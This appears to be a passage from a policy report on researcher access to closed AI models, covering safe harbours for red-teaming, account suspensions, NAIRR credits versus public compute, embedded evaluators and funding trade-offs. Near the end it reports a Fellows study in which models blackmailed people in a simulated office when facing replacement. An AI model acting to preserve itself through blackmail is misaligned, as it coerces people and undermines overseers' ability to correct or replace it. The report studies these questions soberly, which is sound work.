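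Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the next day. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. The limits stayed, but API users would now get a reason with each refusal. Anthropic defended the limits partly on national security grounds and partly because its terms forbid using Claude to build competing models, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the work it was hindering elsewhere.

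Anthropic described this interference in its own safety document. The evidence that researchers avoid topics for fear of losing access is much weaker, and comes mainly from informal conversations that Longpre and colleagues had among themselves and with others in the field. Some researchers waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Some chose milder attacks or worked on text when images would have been more provocative, and some shared their findings only with close contacts.

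Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they heard only from people who had chosen to do safety research, so they missed anyone whom fear had kept out of the field. They cite a report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X for fear of a lawsuit, but have no similar count for AI models. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax" and list dozens of published attacks on commercial models. So fear hasn't stopped this research, though it may well have influenced what researchers choose to test. Funders could find out by asking grantees every year whether they had dropped a planned test for fear of losing their account.

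### The case for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue them. American companies could otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or the part of copyright law that forbids getting round technical locks. To qualify, researchers would have to stay within agreed systems, respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential, usually for 90 days. The promise wouldn't protect anyone from criminal charges.

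The second promise, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend researchers' accounts for the same work. Universities or a public body such as the National AI Research Resource could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, and reinstate anyone they suspended unfairly.

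The proposal is based on a comparison of seven companies' policies. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as account break-ins, and didn't cover getting a model to produce hate speech or misinformation. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after it saw a draft of the paper, although Longpre and colleagues found the new scope somewhat unclear.

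"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" calls researcher access programmes "an inadequate substitute for independent research access", because they reach too few kinds of people, provide too little money and leave the company in charge. It mentions a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get in, but this is hearsay. It also says companies often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. OpenAI now promises every applicant an email, while Anthropic still doesn't write to those it turns down.

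The independence objection is the most convincing of the three, and it doesn't depend on favouritism. Even if grants were larger, a company that reads proposals about its own products could still prefer the ones least likely to embarrass it, and outsiders would never see the ones it rejected.

Companies enforce the rules on everyone mainly because they can't see a user's intentions. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work could come from a pharmacologist or from someone planning to poison people, and Anthropic says sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Approval from a university would help, though it can be wrong about its own staff.

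Longpre and colleagues answer that safe harbour protection depends on a researcher's conduct rather than their job title, so someone who broke the disclosure rules would lose it afterwards. This works well for tests that produce racist jokes or copied film frames, which do little damage in a researcher's files. But if a test produces instructions that could help someone make a pathogen, withdrawing protection afterwards may be too late. It therefore seems reasonable to protect research on bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation without prior approval, and to require approval for research on dangerous biology and attacks on computer systems.

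Companies have since moved towards prior approval for research on dangerous subjects, but have done less about other subjects. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, a requirement that rules out many academics. OpenAI says members of Trusted Access for Cyber must still follow its ordinary usage policies. Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. In January 2026, almost two years after the original proposal, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours, but in a narrower form that would protect only people who follow established good practice.

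### Evaluators inside the companies

A few evaluators now have far more access than any grantee. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

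These terms improve on earlier practice. Brundage and colleagues wrote that developers usually granted such access through private contracts, whose terms the public rarely saw, and that developers could strongly influence what evaluators published and when. But readers still can't judge how much a redaction matters without seeing what was removed. Grantees see much less of the model than these evaluators do, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages for their grants mention no right to redact a grantee's paper.

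The placements change very little for ordinary grantees. METR's access doesn't help a sociologist whose account OpenAI has suspended. An evaluator inside the company might be able to find out whether a snapshot changed during a study, which outsiders can only infer. But that check would have to fall within the agreed scope, and the evaluators will probably prioritise dangerous capabilities over gender gaps in medical advice. A company might also point to its evaluators when academics ask for a safe harbour, although four organisations can't cover the questions that thousands of researchers would ask.

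### Who can check a result

Only people the provider gives access to can repeat a study on a closed model. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, an American could have published results on Fable 5 that a German colleague in the same laboratory wasn't allowed to test. Similarly, the second team couldn't repeat the medical audit in full if it worked in a country that one of the three companies didn't serve.

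A team replicating a red-teaming study has to send the same forbidden prompts, but the original team's permission doesn't extend to the new team. The findings that most embarrass a company are therefore the hardest to confirm. A vetted security researcher with a permissive version of a model may also get working code where an ordinary customer gets a refusal, so a paper should state what kind of access its authors had, along with the model's name and the dates.

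### Preparing to lose access

Before any test that might break the rules, the researcher should ask the company for written permission. The request should list the account, the kinds of prompt, the number of calls and the dates. The researcher should also ask who can reverse an automatic suspension and whether the permission will cover a team that repeats the study. Informal support from an employee isn't enough. Anthropic's programmes offer no exemptions, so its answer will probably be no, and the researcher should then run the sensitive part on an open-weight model. The researcher should also ask whether a risky project can have its own account, so that a suspension doesn't stop the rest of the group's work.

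Researchers should keep the study plan, ethics approval and correspondence together in case they need to appeal. Opening a new account under another name would be a mistake, because it would make honest research look like an attempt to evade the rules.

The next precaution is to budget for a second model, which has to come from a different developer because switching clouds may not restore access. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the model also disappeared from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. For a study built on GPT-6.2 Astra, repeating 20,000 calls on Claude Opus 5.5 in batches would cost roughly $100 to $600, depending on the length of the replies. The researcher should include the second model in the pilot, so that the program already works with it. A study of AI models in general can be finished on the second model, but a study of the first model specifically can't.

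Nobody can suspend a model that the researcher has downloaded. Longpre and colleagues found that red-teamers favoured Meta's Llama models partly for this reason. Licences still apply, and Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation, but Meta can't delete the researcher's copy. The open-weight model that the audit already includes for comparison can serve as a fallback.

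A researcher whose account is suspended keeps only the replies saved on their own disk, so the program should write each reply there as it arrives. Batched jobs need more care because their results stay with the provider until someone downloads them. Splitting 20,000 calls into twenty batches of 1,000, and downloading each batch's results before submitting the next, limits the loss to one batch. The forum post *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error* reports that a ban took away more than two years of work as well as prepaid API credits, though this too is one user's unverified account.

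Sending the calls in random order already protects the audit from a change to the model, and it also limits the damage from a suspension. Suppose a company cuts off the account after 12,000 of its 20,000 calls. Each description will have about 12 replies instead of 20, and the margin of error on the average gender gap will grow only from 1.6 points to about 2.0. If the program had sent all the male versions first, the researcher would have every reply about the men but only a fifth of the replies about the women.

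## Comparing credit programmes with other ways of funding research

Researchers can prepare for a suspension or a model's retirement, but they can rarely change a credit programme's terms. Funders, universities and governments can negotiate those terms before accepting a company's credits, or pay for something else. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the most useful case to study because its pilot provided both credits for closed models and supercomputer time.

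The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, launched the pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies contributed computers and data, and companies contributed their products. NSF lists these contributions on its programme page.

| Partner | Contribution | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Research on safety, evaluation and effects on society |
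| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure cloud credits | None listed; comes with access to models, including OpenAI's |
| Nvidia | $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud | None listed |
| Voltage Park | One million processor-hours | None listed |

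### Why the dollar figures aren't comparable

Adding up the table would produce a meaningless total, because API credits and processor hours can't be exchanged for each other. At current prices, OpenAI's $1 million in credits would buy about 96 million of the medical audit's calls to GPT-6.2 Astra, if they were sent in batches and the replies were short. Voltage Park's million hours are on Nvidia H100s, according to NSF. They would cover about 300 training runs of a model with a billion weights, even at the speed assumed earlier for the older A100.

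Companies also count credits at list price. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a training session for applicants, shows a sample request from a public data website with a million visitors a month. The request was for a year's use of GPT-4o and no hardware. The applicants multiplied 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month by OpenAI's prices, and asked for $16,000. (Their monthly figure of $1,335 should have been $1,375.) If OpenAI had then doubled its prices, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon this month, the same tokens would have counted as a gift twice as large.

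Serving those tokens normally costs the company less than the list price, but companies don't publish how much less. If answering a dollar's worth of queries costs 40 cents and a quarter of the credits expire unspent, a $1 million gift costs the donor $300,000. The real cost is higher if the company is short of processors and has to turn away paying customers. Gifts of cloud computing are just as hard to value. NSF gives no hourly rate for Nvidia's $24 million, which would buy 12 million processor-hours at $2 an hour but only 4 million at $6.

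A dollar of credits is worth at most a dollar to a researcher, and usually less, because cash could buy the same queries, queries to a rival's model, or a research assistant's time to label text. A university that reports $100,000 of donated credits alongside $100,000 of cash therefore overstates its research budget. A better figure for the credits is what its researchers would have paid for the same work without the donation.

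### What researchers asked for

In the first round of the National AI Research Resource pilot, in May 2024, 50 projects got positive reviews but resources were available for only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. All 35 were assigned to public machines. Of these, 27 used NSF's systems, mostly the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois, according to NCSA, the centre that runs it. Company resources were added in the next round.

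By April 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted 266 projects with agency support and 172 with industry support, including some with both. The industry figure combines processors, software and model credits, so we can't tell from it how many researchers wanted model queries.

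There are signs that processors were scarcer. In January 2026, Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause" without giving a reason, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still available. Projects may have claimed all the cloud resources, since Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* had warned that resources could leave the list once claimed, or the companies may have stopped contributing. GovTech's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* describes a shortage of graphics processors as a limit for both new and experienced users. A count of requests for each resource would be better evidence. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would require NAIRR's operator to publish annual performance reports, which could include such a count.

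NSF reported more than 600 research projects earlier this year and over 800 in September, when it announced a permanent operations centre. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with its counterpart in Texas, on an award of $35 million over five years. Bruch gives a figure of about 900, which includes educators as well as research teams.

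The centre makes NAIRR's administration permanent, but researchers will still depend on what agencies and companies choose to contribute. The award pays for coordination, not for research or hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A separate $100 million programme, which will start with ten regional hubs, may add some capacity (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

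### Three views of what to fund

The first argument for credits is that most scientists want answers from a good model, whether they are historians sorting letters or chemists searching the literature. A university that gave them a server instead would have to hire someone to run it, and the server still couldn't run GPT or Claude. Queries also spread the benefits of frontier AI quickly, because a small college with no computing centre gets the same model as Stanford. Michael and Middelkoop called the data website's request "excellent", although it needed no computing of its own. Antypas concluded from the pilot's first year that a public-private programme offers a much richer choice of resources than a purely public one.

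This view is convincing for people who use AI as a tool, but nobody has shown that most applicants for AI research funding do so. Some projects need both kinds of support. Bates reports in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* that a University of Michigan team used Nvidia's and Microsoft's clouds together with OpenAI's models to look for energy-storage materials.

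Supporters of public compute argue that scientists must be able to take apart the models they study without a company's permission. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025) warns of "resource consolidation in the hands of a few companies". Public machines can support work that has no commercial value yet, and open-weight models let later teams repeat it. OpenAI or Anthropic credits would have been little use to two projects that relied on public machines. At Stevens Institute of Technology, Feng Liu fine-tunes models to help doctors find the part of the brain that causes a patient's seizures, and GovTech reports that NAIRR's processors cut the training time from weeks to days. Doctoral students at the University of Utah used a public supercomputer to test whether compressed models remain reliable.

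Researchers can also use public compute without running a server. Deems (2026) points out in *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* that Purdue and Indiana universities host models that researchers can query. The National Research Platform (NRP), another shared academic system, says its API works with programs written for OpenAI's. Public compute can arrive sooner than credits. ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates supercomputers for all kinds of research, approves 91 per cent of projects, and a typical project goes from request to first use in about nine days. NAIRR can take three months to decide, and its projects must finish within 12 months, the same limit as OpenAI's grants.

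The main weakness of public compute is its small scale. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the pilot's first machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. The time set aside for AI projects came to roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train GPT-3, a 2020 model, about ten times if the machines ran at full speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a congressional committee that NAIRR should reserve part of its resources for a few very large projects each year, according to the American Institute of Physics. That would allow more ambitious experiments but leave less compute for other projects.

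People who want companies to open up their closed models think that neither credits nor public compute addresses the main problem, which is that researchers can't look inside the models the public uses. Credits only let researchers query those models, and public compute only runs other ones. Only the companies can grant deeper access. Supporters also want a safe harbour for honest research and continued access to retired models. A government that buys AI services and accepts donated credits has some leverage to ask for these things.

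For a government with a fixed budget, public compute seems the best use of the money. Companies already give some queries away, and a few thousand dollars in cash buys many more, but a researcher who needs ten training runs has few other ways to get them. The government should also ask companies for deeper access, since asking costs almost nothing, but it can't plan a research programme around the answer because companies can refuse.

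### Who chooses the topics

OpenAI and Anthropic decided much of what their gifts to NAIRR could support by attaching conditions to them. A researcher who wanted to study Claude's effect on office jobs couldn't have used a gift reserved for climate projects.

NAIRR partly separates donors from applicants. At least two reviewers assess each proposal before a committee matches the successful ones with resources. But every provider has a representative on that committee, which can change the amount or type of resource a project receives. Applicants who want only government resources can ask to be hidden from the companies, according to Dahan and colleagues. Researchers who plan to test OpenAI's models with OpenAI's credits need that protection most, but they can't get it because they are requesting a company's resources.

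Governments also favour certain topics. In 2024 NAIRR's priorities included AI safety, cancer and climate change. By September 2025 the list no longer named any of these, though it did include AI "interpretability, security and trust". Projects on other subjects could still apply but had lower priority. As written, the terms of Anthropic's gift then suited a climate scientist better than NSF's own priorities did. Researchers are therefore safest with several sources of support that have different priorities.

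### Does company support change the research?

The clearest evidence about credits is in the written conditions, which openly favour some topics over others. Evidence of subtler influence is weak and consists mainly of the informal reports that Longpre and colleagues collected. No study seems to compare the findings of researchers who received credits with those of similar researchers who didn't.

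The evidence about corporate funding in general is better, but little of it concerns grants for AI research. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely than other studies to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. In AI, Joel Klinger and colleagues reported in 2020 that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research.

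Neither finding shows that $1,000 of credits would change what anyone publishes. A drug company may pay for an entire trial and help design it, while most credit grants cover a small part of a project's cost. Klinger's comparison includes companies' own researchers, whose employers can tell them what to work on. The medical evidence is still a good reason to be cautious when a company supports tests of its own product, as it would in the medical audit.

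NAIRR's records could allow a more direct test. The programme publishes each project's leader, title, abstract and the resources it received. Someone could count how many projects that used OpenAI's credits led to published criticism of OpenAI's models, then do the same for similar projects on public machines. Researchers who ask for credits probably differ from those who ask for processors, so the fairest comparison would be among projects that the matching committee moved from one resource to another.

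### Mixed funding and the Anthropic Fellows

Some programmes pay for computing more flexibly. Anthropic gives each participant in its Fellows programme about $15,000 a month for compute, plus a stipend, during four months of AI safety research. The compute funding totals about $60,000, sixty times the largest grant under OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. At $2 an hour per processor, $15,000 would rent ten processors around the clock for a month.

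Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether fellows can spend the money on rented processors, other companies' models or only Anthropic's own services, so applicants would need to ask. Judging by the published projects, the programme as a whole appears to support a wide range of work. Fellows have built a public tool that traces the steps inside a model, which requires access to its activations. They have also tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated office, which requires querying all of them. Neither project shows what the monthly allowance itself paid for.

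The programme is less independent than an ordinary grant. Anthropic's staff propose the projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with a mentor. More than 35 per cent of past fellows have joined Anthropic full time, so the programme also serves as recruitment. Fellows can still publish results that embarrass their sponsor, such as the finding that models from several companies, including Anthropic's, resorted to blackmail in the simulated office when they faced replacement. But outsiders can't see which projects mentors were unwilling to propose.

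### A test for judging a programme

A funder deciding whether to accept or copy a programme can ask five questions.

1. What share of the applicants' research questions can queries answer? The funder should ask researchers before it announces what is on offer, because a credit programme mostly attracts people whose questions suit credits.
2. How long does the support last? A written guarantee should cover the prices and the model snapshot as well as the balance.
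3. Can a second team get access to the same model after the paper appears?
4. Who selects the projects, and can the donor block one?
5. Where does a researcher go whose work needs weights?

Suppose 100 researchers at a university describe the study they would most like to do. Sixty only need to query models, which costs an average of $5,000 per study. Another 25 need $8,000 of processor time each to examine or fine-tune an open-weight model, and 15 need $20,000 each to train small models. The university is considering two programmes. In the first, a company offers $1 million of its own credits. In the second, the university spends $1 million of its own money: $300,000 on queries to any company's models, $500,000 on processors, $100,000 on technical support, and $100,000 on human labels and replication.

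| Question | $1 million in credits | $1 million in mixed support |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | 60 of 100 | All 100 |
| Duration | 12 months; prices and models may change | Three years; closed models may still change |
| Replication | Only while the model is on sale, and a second team needs its own credits | Open weights stay on file, and a reserve pays for second teams; closed models still retire |
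| Selection | The company | An independent panel |
| Work that needs weights | No support | $500,000 of processor time |

The credit programme does worse on every question, and it is also worth less than its $1 million face value. The 60 projects that can use the credits need only $300,000, so the other $700,000 expires unless researchers find more queries to run. If answering queries costs the company 40 cents per dollar of credit, the programme costs it $120,000 at that level of use.

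But the credits are free to the university, while the mixed programme costs it $1 million. If the company's models and conditions suit all 60 query projects, the university could accept the credits and provide the rest of the mixed programme for $700,000. Accepting them would be a mistake only if the university treated them as a reason not to spend the $700,000.

The result depends heavily on how many researchers could use credits for their work. In a biology faculty where 95 of 100 researchers want an AI agent to help with their analysis, at $10,000 each, the same gift would support $950,000 of work, and most of the mixed programme's processors would sit idle. In an institute that studies the internal workings of models, perhaps ten researchers in 100 could do their main project with credits.

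The university should ask the company for better terms before accepting. The company could state the gift in tokens on a named model snapshot, so that a price rise doesn't shrink it, and let unspent credits carry over. It could also leave selection to the university's panel and promise credits to any team that repeats a published study. At 40 cents per dollar of credit, repeating ten of the $5,000 studies would cost the company about $20,000. If the company won't agree to any of this, the credits are still useful for pilots and for work with checkable results.
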